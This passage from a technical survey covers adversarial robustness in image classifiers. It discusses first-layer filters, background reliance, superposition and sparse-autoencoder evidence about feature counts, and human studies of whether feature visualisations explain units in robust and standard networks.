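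The first layer was also very different. In almost all the robust CIFAR networks, many of its filters only add up the colour channels at one pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper think these filters act as thresholds when combined with the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero. For example, if a unit responds only above a brightness of 0.5, changing a pixel from 0.40 to 0.43 has no effect on it. In activation maps, such units removed perturbations from parts of an image, though a threshold cannot remove a perturbation where the unit is already active.

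These differences almost disappeared on ImageNet. The divergence between robust and standard filters, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The CIFAR networks had on average more than four times as many 3 × 3 filters as the ImageNet networks, so standard training on these easier datasets may leave many filters unused. Gavrikov and Keuper raise this possibility and note that standard ImageNet networks have diverse filters without being robust.

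The findings of more diverse filters and simpler units are compatible, because filter diversity refers to the arrangement of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter, while NetDissect measures what a channel responds to after many layers of processing. In the first layer of AlexNet, however, where the filters are 11 × 11, Chen and colleagues found the robust filters less diverse, with many black-and-white edge detectors in place of coloured ones.

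### Reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than standard ones did, especially after ℓ2 training. A network that used an object's shape should instead depend little on what surrounds the object. The paper tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks, including ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, which place objects on artificial backgrounds, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. An exception was Salient ImageNet-1M, where ℓ∞ networks remained relatively sensitive to the object itself.

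A linear model explains why training against small perturbations can have this effect. Moayeri and colleagues studied predictions $\theta\cdot x$ of a number, where some inputs are *core* features that determine the answer and others are *spurious* features that only correlate with it. With Gaussian data, the expected squared error under attack is

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

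where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack and $\|\theta\|_*$ is the dual norm, as in Goh's formula for linear features. The model can lower this error by reducing $\|\theta\|_*$, even if its clean predictions get slightly worse.

Suppose the object and the background each provide one number that equals the correct answer. Weights of (1, 0) use only the object, and weights of (½, ½) use both and predict equally well. For an ℓ2 attacker, using both lowers the dual norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, which makes the model more robust. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1. But if the background number is three times as large, weights of (0, ⅓) reduce that sum to ⅓, and the ℓ∞-trained model will also rely on the background. Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Performance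 also fell more in models that used the spurious features when the correlation changed at test time.

This result is compatible with the MNIST experiment of Srinivas and colleagues, in which adversarial training made a network less sensitive to an added letter. That letter had no relation to the label, so the network could ignore it without losing accuracy. In photographs, backgrounds do help to predict the class, and they are often large and high in contrast, which makes them hard to change with a small perturbation. Moayeri and colleagues also found that stronger spurious correlations in the training data increased accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlations. Some of a network's measured robustness may therefore come from its use of the background.

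## Whether robust networks pack fewer features into each layer

Chen and colleagues found that channels in a robust AlexNet responded to fewer labelled concepts, on average, than channels in the standard one. This may be because standard networks store more features than their layers have room for, so each unit has to respond to several. If adversarial training reduced this crowding, that could explain both why robust networks are harder to attack and why pictures of their units are easier to read. Toy models support the idea, but measurements on real image classifiers have given conflicting results.

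### Superposition and interference

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer's activations are a sum of features, each with its own direction:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A layer with $N$ units has room for only $N$ directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. It works when the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one image.

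The cost of superposition is interference. If every $v_i$ has length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because most of the $a_i$ are zero.

Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model in 2022 that makes interference easy to measure. Its input $x$ is a list of features, which the model has to squeeze into a smaller number of hidden dimensions and then rebuild:

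$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $W^\top W$ contains the overlap of every pair of features.

The smallest example has two features and one hidden dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The two features point in opposite directions, so they are called antipodal. The input (0.8, 0) gives $h = 0.8$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The input (0, 0.5) also comes back unchanged. The model fails only when both features are present. For example, (0.8, 0.5) comes back as (0.3, 0). The rarer such inputs are, the more the model benefits from storing both features.

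### Attacking one feature through many others

An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary data never contain. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 other features and has a bias of −0.3. An ordinary input might contain three of the 400 at full strength. Together they add 0.3 to the target's output, which the bias cancels.

Suppose an attacker raises all 400 features by 0.05. The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.05^2} = 1$, and it adds $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2.0$ to the target, or 1.7 after the bias. A perturbation of the same length aimed directly at the target would add only 1.0. The best mixture of the two adds $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The other features matter even more to an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.05, who can add only 0.05 to the target directly but 2.0 through them.

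The attacker's advantage grows with the number of features per dimension. If $M$ features of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of any feature with all $M$ features, including itself, add up to $M/m$, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 can add at most $\sqrt{M/m}$ to one feature. The example corresponds to 401 features in about 80 dimensions, or five per dimension. Without superposition the ratio is 1, so attacking through other features gains nothing.

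In the toy model, the attacker can change every feature freely, but in an image classifier the attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine which features the attacker can move independently. The calculation therefore shows how superposition could make a network vulnerable, but not how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### From crowded layers to muddled pictures

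Superposition would also explain why pictures of units in standard networks are hard to read. If a layer holds more features than it has units, some units must respond to several unrelated features. Researchers call these units *polysemantic*, and units that respond to a single feature *monosemantic*.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.7 for dog snouts, 0.5 for car wheels and 0.1 for each of 100 other features. Suppose also that each feature corresponds to a separate image pattern of equal size. Activation maximisation then adds each pattern in proportion to its weight, as in the earlier example of a linear unit. The 100 weak patterns make up 57% of the squared length of the change, although none would be visible alone. The picture would probably look like a snout and a wheel covered in noise. With less superposition, the unit could have fewer of these weak connections.

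Units can still mix features in a layer with less superposition. For example, 20 features can be at right angles to each other in a layer of 20 units but rotated relative to the units, so that every unit responds to several features. Training can also mix features unnecessarily. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that, when features were sparse, steering training towards a different minimum of the loss made small networks more monosemantic without reducing their performance.

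### Toy models with more and less superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis used the toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, to test whether superposition and robustness affect each other. They measured superposition as features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/20$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. This sum approximates the number of features the model stores, because a stored feature has a direction of length close to 1 and an ignored feature has one of length close to 0.

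For the first test, they trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Models stored more features when the features were rarer. They then attacked each model with a single gradient step whose length was 10% of the average input's, and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed antipodal pairs. The dip makes sense because raising one feature of such a pair pushes the other below zero, where ReLU removes the effect.

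This test varies the inputs between models as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this but argue that the difference in inputs should weaken the effect they found, because an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer paths through the ReLUs.

For the second test, Gorton and Lewis kept the data the same and trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than standard models trained on equally sparse data. In one pair of models they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one. The robust models were also less vulnerable than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

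### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNets

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so nobody can count them directly. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates a layer's activations $h$ by a sparse sum $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction and most of the $z_i$ should be zero. One type of SAE keeps only the $k$ largest $z_i$. Another adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ to the squared reconstruction error.

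Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four ResNet-18s, one standard and three adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They rescaled the activations so that differences in scale between networks would not affect the results, and allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. At all three settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as less superposition, because an SAE has more to reconstruct when a layer of fixed size holds more features.

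They could not think of another way for robust training to lower the error, but robust networks may activate fewer features at a time because they ignore many details of an image. Suppose two layers of 512 units each hold 100 features at right angles, so that neither uses superposition. A typical image activates 60 features in the first layer and 30 in the second. An SAE limited to 32 active features can reconstruct the second layer perfectly but not the first. SAE error therefore depends on both how much the features overlap and how many of them each image activates.

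The description of the networks also contains an error, either in the widths or in the name of the architecture. Gorton and Lewis call the networks ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are those of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The comparison between robust and standard networks would still hold in either case, but the results would be harder to compare with other work on ResNet-18s.

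They also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images of each kind.

| Layer | Clean | One-step attack | PGD attack | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 times |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 times |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 times |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 times |
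| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 times |

One would expect this if PGD reached its target by nudging many overlapping features, as in the example with 400 features. But an SAE trained on clean activations may need more features to describe any unfamiliar input, and the table has no control such as random noise of the same size. The one-step attack also fools standard networks fairly often, but it hardly changes the count in the last stage.

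### Predicting attacks from interference

The toy model rebuilds its input rather than classifying it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied classification in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$.

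To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker has to raise $(w_k - w_j)\cdot h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best ℓ2 perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The perturbation changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, even if that class seems unrelated to $j$ or $k$. This would explain why perturbations look arbitrary. PGD found almost exactly these perturbations, with an average cosine similarity to the formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

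More crowding also made the network easier to attack. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the correct label unchanged.

The same theory could explain why attacks on one network can also fool another. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

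Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When an attack on a CIFAR-10 image changes the network's classification from "truck" to "car", the overlaps between the class vectors $w_c$ predict how the scores of the other eight classes should change. The correlation between these predictions and the estimated effect of real perturbations was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Some of this trend is probably due to geometry. In two dimensions, there are few ways to favour "car" over "truck", so the effect on the other classes is fairly predictable whatever made the network vulnerable.

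Stevinson and colleagues also widened the final layer from 2 to 10 dimensions, which reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They take this as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. Removing most of the interference between classes also did not make the network robust. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, so the result does not refute the wider theory. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they did not study adversarial training.

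*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models using more monosemantic features also performed better with noisy inputs and noisy labels, though random noise is a much weaker test than a worst-case perturbation.

### Networks that gain features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. The paper tested the prediction that, if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere.

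They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated what share $p_i$ of the total activation each SAE feature accounted for over many images. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is only 2.6, because rare or weak features count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives features per unit, and a ratio above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models, where the amount of superposition is known, this measure correlated with it at 0.94.

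Bereska and colleagues then compared standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and the network width.

- **Difficulty of the task.** With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most to double. With ten, it reduced the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two greyscale datasets, showed larger reductions than MNIST.
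- **Width of the network.** Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.
- **Depth within the network.** In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, middle layers hardly changed, and deep layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. At a quarter of the usual width, the growth in the deep layers disappeared.

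Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to lose some. They could not explain some exceptions to this pattern. Sometimes a small budget increased the number of features and a larger one reduced it below the starting point, and networks trained on two classes occasionally had fewer features than those trained on three.

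### Comparing the two results

The fourfold growth seems to contradict the finding that SAEs reconstruct robust ResNets more accurately, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Measure | SAE error with a fixed number of active features | Effective features over the whole dataset |
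| SAE size | 8 features per unit | 4 features per unit |
| Activations rescaled | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Result in robust networks | Lower error | Fewer features in early layers, more in deep ones |

The difference in datasets alone could explain the disagreement. Sorting ImageNet into 1,000 classes is far harder for a ResNet than sorting CIFAR-10 into ten. The capacity account therefore predicts that robust training will push an ImageNet network towards fewer features, which is how Gorton and Lewis interpret their result.

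The measures could also disagree about the same network. Suppose a standard layer has 200 equally common features, with 40 active on each image, and the robust version has 400, with 10 active on each image. The robust layer has twice as many effective features. But an SAE limited to 32 active features would probably reconstruct the robust layer better, because it can include all 10 of the features active on an image, compared with at most 32 of the 40 in the standard layer.

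Each measure has weaknesses. Bereska and colleagues use the same SAE activation penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$, for every network. If a network's activations double in size, the squared error can quadruple while the penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half as much influence and the SAE tends to use more features. Adversarial training may change the scale of a layer's activations, and this alone could change $F$. When Bereska and colleagues tested SAEs on a simple task, a penalty that was too weak made the feature count keep growing as the SAE got larger.

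An increase in $F$ does not necessarily mean superposition either. The adversarial training results are ratios between robust and standard networks. If a layer of 512 units went from 50 effective features to 200, the number of features would quadruple but still be far below one per unit.

The strength of the training on CIFAR-10 is also unclear. The paper lists budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 without giving separate ones for CIFAR-10. If these are ℓ∞ budgets, they are at least three times the usual 8/255. The attack used ten steps of 2/255, which can move a colour value by at most 0.078, so the actual budgets were probably smaller.

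Neither result therefore refutes the other. The clearest test would be to apply both measures to the same networks, with rescaled activations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that these studies use different proxies and report different trends. It calls it an open question whether a network of fixed size can become more robust by reducing the overlap between its features without losing performance.

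### Which features disappear

Even where robust training reduces the number of features, the count does not show which ones are lost. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces superposition.

Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. When all the features were alike, adversarially trained models dropped more of them than standard models did. Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features, labelled "robust", by 6 and those of the other 70, labelled "non-robust", by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, the standard models dropped none.

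The data almost guarantee this result, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. At a sparsity of 0.9, each feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a value between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. After scaling, a robust feature is between 5.4 and 6 when present, and a non-robust one is at most 0.2. The attack budget is 10% of the average length of an input, or roughly 0.9. An attacker can therefore change any non-robust feature by more than four times its largest possible value, but a robust one by only about a sixth of its value.

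The model also loses almost nothing by dropping the weak features, so it would be surprising if adversarial training kept them. On average, the 70 non-robust features together contribute about 0.25 to the squared length of an input, and the 30 robust ones contribute about 98. Ignoring all 70 therefore leaves out less than 0.3% of what the model has to rebuild.

The comparison with standard models shows that the attacks, and not just the small values, cause the model to drop these features. But it is weak evidence about photographs, where some non-robust features are very useful, as the experiments with mislabelled images showed. The toy model also has no classes, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is small compared with the attack. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the usual definition.

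The paper also claims that the dropped features interfere more with other features than the ones the model keeps. The printed formula cannot show this because it uses $WW^\top$, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units, while comparing features requires the 100 × 100 matrix $W^\top W$. The paper's description refers to the columns of $W$, so the actual calculation may have used the correct matrix. Scaling every column to length 1 first would cause another problem, because a dropped feature's column has almost zero length and the scaling would magnify whatever tiny values remained after training.

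### A comparison in a language model

A newer comparison by the same author controls the training more carefully, but it uses text rather than images. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi trained standard and adversarial versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, from the same pretrained copy and on the same billion tokens. The adversarial attacks perturbed the vectors that represent the tokens.

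SAEs of equal size reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard model's, or about 12% less after rescaling. Elimadi also tested whether the models could work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Both models were more than 99% accurate, but the robust one had 1,196 active SAE features at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the standard one.

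These results agree with those of Gorton and Lewis, though the difference in error is small. However, the robust model's score on a task about comparing years fell from 0.671 to 0.442, and Elimadi warns that its lower feature count on that task may partly reflect this weaker performance.

Fewer active features did not always make the model's mechanism simpler. Elimadi searched for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced each model's behaviour on the sentences with two people. Recovering 90% of that behaviour took 1,000 connections in the robust model and 4,000 in the standard model, but recovering 70% took 1,000 in the robust model and only 512 in the standard model.

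### Feature counts and readable pictures

The capacity account is hard to reconcile with the pictures from robust networks. Engstrom and colleagues' main pictures come from the deepest layer of a wide network trained on an easy task, telling nine kinds of animal apart. If the pattern Bereska and colleagues found on smaller datasets also holds here, adversarial training should have increased the number of features in that layer. Yet the pictures were clear, and those from the much harder full ImageNet task looked about the same.

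The number of features is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the pictures are readable. Which features a network has may matter more. A network could produce clearer pictures even with more features in total, if it lost features that respond to patterns people overlook and gained others that respond to visible parts of objects. This would also fit the gradient experiments, in which robust training reduced sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images.

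Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single SAE on a standard network and a robust one together. Matching its features across the two networks could then show whether robust training replaces fragile features with different ones or adds new versions of existing features.

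## Whether the images explain the network

A clear visualisation of a unit can still give the wrong idea of how the unit responds to photographs. Activation maximisation finds an image that strongly activates a unit, but it doesn't ensure that photographs activate the unit in the same way. Most tests of this have used standard networks, and only some of those tests have a counterpart for robust networks.

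### Comparing paths through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a sanity check for visualisations. If an optimised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in the middle layers as well as the last. They tested this on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), using units in the last layer because each should respond to one known class.

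1. Make several visualisations of a class unit with the recipe of Olah and colleagues.
2. Run the visualisations through the network, along with photographs of the same class and of other classes, and record the activations in every layer.
3. For each layer, compute the Spearman correlation between the activations that two images produce. This compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. It equals 1 if the order is the same and is close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
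4. Average the correlations over many pairs to get $r_{\text{vis}}$ for a visualisation and a photograph of its class, $r_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of one class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes.
5. Rescale the result for each layer:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.25, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.26, the score is 0.2.

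A complete comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, ten visualisations of each, and a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The similarity score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity score rose only in the last third, where some rise is unavoidable because the search raises the class score, which the last layers compute. The low similarity in the middle layers is more of a problem, since Olah and colleagues had described some of these layers as detecting parts of objects. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

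Visualisations look unlike anything in the training set, which could explain the low scores. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two sets of unfamiliar photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both sets, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though visualisations may be much further from the training images than NINCO's photographs are.

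The check appears to compare activations position by position, which probably lowers the scores. The evidence is that the largest layer contributes 802,816 values, or 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. A visualisation that shows a cat's ear in one corner, or repeats it all over the image, would get a low score even if it activated the right channels. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would separate differences in features from differences in layout.

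Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This seems slightly too strong a conclusion to draw from one network and one visualisation method, but the check does show that an image can strongly activate a class unit even when its activations in most earlier layers don't resemble those of photographs of the class. A visualisation therefore shows one way to activate the unit, and photographs may activate it differently.

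Passing the check would not make a visualisation trustworthy either. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, but all the cows in the training set stand on grass, and the unit's visualisation shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The visualisation would pass because it activates the same units as the photographs, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. The photographs that activate a unit most would also pass, because they are photographs.

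### What a maximum reveals about a function

The same paper asks whether a better search could make visualisations reliable. It treats a unit as a function $f$ from images, with $d$ colour values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the search works perfectly and finds the images with the lowest and highest activation anywhere:

$$\Phi(f) = \big(x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f(x_{\min}),\; f(x_{\max})\big).$$

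A viewer then uses some rule $D$ to predict, from these two images and two numbers alone, how the unit responds to every other image. A rule that always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range.

The theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better for general neural networks. For every rule $D$ and every network unit $f$, there is another network unit $f'$ with the same lowest and highest images and values, for which

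$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof can be illustrated with an image that has a single colour value $x$. One function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 1$. Another rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays there. Both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a viewer who sees only those points cannot tell them apart. At $x = 0.5$ the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Neural networks can represent both functions exactly.

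Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. The table lists what Geirhos and colleagues proved for different kinds of function. Here, "linear" includes a linear function plus a constant.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict the activation | Can predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
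| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as colour values rise | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It changes at most $L$ times as fast as the image, with $L$ known | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It is linear, with more than one colour value | No | No |
| It is linear, with one colour value | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

In an earlier section, the picture of a linear unit was its starting image plus its weights. The result for linear units is different here because of the limit on the search. For example, in an image of two pixels, the units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum when the two pixels are black and their maximum when both are white, so their extreme images are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and these values swap when only the second pixel is white.

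If the image starts from grey and can move only 0.1 in ℓ2 norm, the picture of the first unit brightens the first pixel by 0.099 and the second by 0.011, which reveals the ratio of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation or unbounded inputs could make linear functions predictable. Practical methods limit or regularise the search, so for simple units they can reveal more than the theorem suggests. For a deep network, they still show the unit's behaviour along only a few paths.

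The theorem also describes the worst case, since it establishes only that a misleading partner $f'$ exists for every unit. Even the row for trained networks assumes only that the network is the best fit to some dataset, which need not consist of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training on real images produces units that a visualisation misrepresents, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce.

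They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading but its accuracy hardly changes. This also works on a robust ResNet-50.

### Does robust training answer these objections?

Nobody appears to have published the sanity check for a robust network. This gap is significant because the usual argument for robust networks is that their images show what the networks use. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. The experiment would need only a robust network and, as a control, a standard network of the same architecture.

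They also examined a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In standard networks, visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph. In the robust network, the activation ranges for visualisations and photographs were closer together, and some units responded slightly more to certain photographs than to their own visualisations. Robust units therefore seem to respond less extremely to optimised images.

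Even so, the images are easy to tell apart from photographs. A small classifier trained to distinguish visualisations of the standard Inception-V1 from photographs did the same for visualisations of the robust ResNet-50, with 99.19% accuracy. This does not show how the network processes the images, since two images can look different and still activate the same units.

Robust units change slowly, but adversarial training does not guarantee that they fall under the table's narrow exception for functions with a small $L$. In the example with a single colour value, the two functions have a steepest slope of 2, so ruling them out requires an $L$ below 2. If the same limit held for a whole image under the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of 4/255 could change a unit's activation by at most about 3% of its full range, for any possible image. Adversarial training controls the loss rather than single units,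 and only near the training images.

Even the smallest possible $L$ would not be enough for an image with more than one pixel. The output of each two-pixel unit above changes by at most the largest change to a pixel, which is as stable as a unit that goes from 0 to 1 can be under the ℓ∞ norm. Yet the two units have the same extreme images and respond very differently to other images. Robust training can therefore make misleading units less likely but cannot rule them out.

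Geirhos and colleagues started from photographs that strongly activated a unit and measured how much the gradient turned during the first steps of the search. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret when its gradient turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Geirhos and colleagues found no relation between interpretability and the straightness of the whole path, and they call the evidence preliminary. Robust training could make units easier to interpret if it makes gradients change more gradually, but that remains untested.

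### Predicting how a unit responds

If a visualisation explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's response to new photographs. When Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL, participants rated how clear the pictures looked, which is an easier test.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well images help people predict the activations of units in Inception-V1. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the strong one. As a guide, they saw either images optimised for the unit or other photographs that produced extreme activations in it. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.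 With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster.

People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others, and units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

The photographs had an advantage in this test because the guide images and the photographs in the question came from the same dataset, and both activated the unit strongly. If a unit responds to feathers, both sets will mostly show birds, and a participant can match birds with birds without working out that feathers matter. Optimised images are supposed to avoid this problem.

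In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed most of this advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. In one copy, the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a bird, for example, both copies show the same bird, so recognising it doesn't help. Participants have to know whether the head or the wing matters more to the unit.

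| Test | Participants | No guide images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, several guide images (Borowski and colleagues) | 10 people in a laboratory | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, one guide image (Borowski and colleagues) | From a group of 23 | – | 65% | 73% |
| Two covered patches (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Crowd workers, 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 67% |
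| Two covered patches (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Two of the researchers | 62% | 69% | 73% |

The photographs' lead disappeared among the crowd workers, as expected if part of it came from matching similar scenes, but optimised images did not take the lead either. People scored 67% with a mix of optimised images and photographs, and 66% with photographs in which everything was blurred except the most important patch. They scored 60% without any guide, probably because they assumed that the most prominent object mattered, so optimised images improved their predictions by only about 7 points. Optimised images may separate causes from mere correlations, as claimed, but this did not help people much.

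Neither experiment included a robust network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later repeated the test with two photographs on nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They chose 84 random units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit.

With optimised images, people predicted the robust ResNet-50's units significantly better than the standard one's. The robust network also outperformed every other network tested with these images except GoogLeNet. The researchers left out vision transformers because they had no satisfactory way to visualise them. These results are the best direct evidence that robust training makes pictures of units more informative, because the experiment measured what people can do with the pictures. The comparison with GoogLeNet may underrate the robust network,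 since researchers had developed most of the visualisation method on GoogLeNet.

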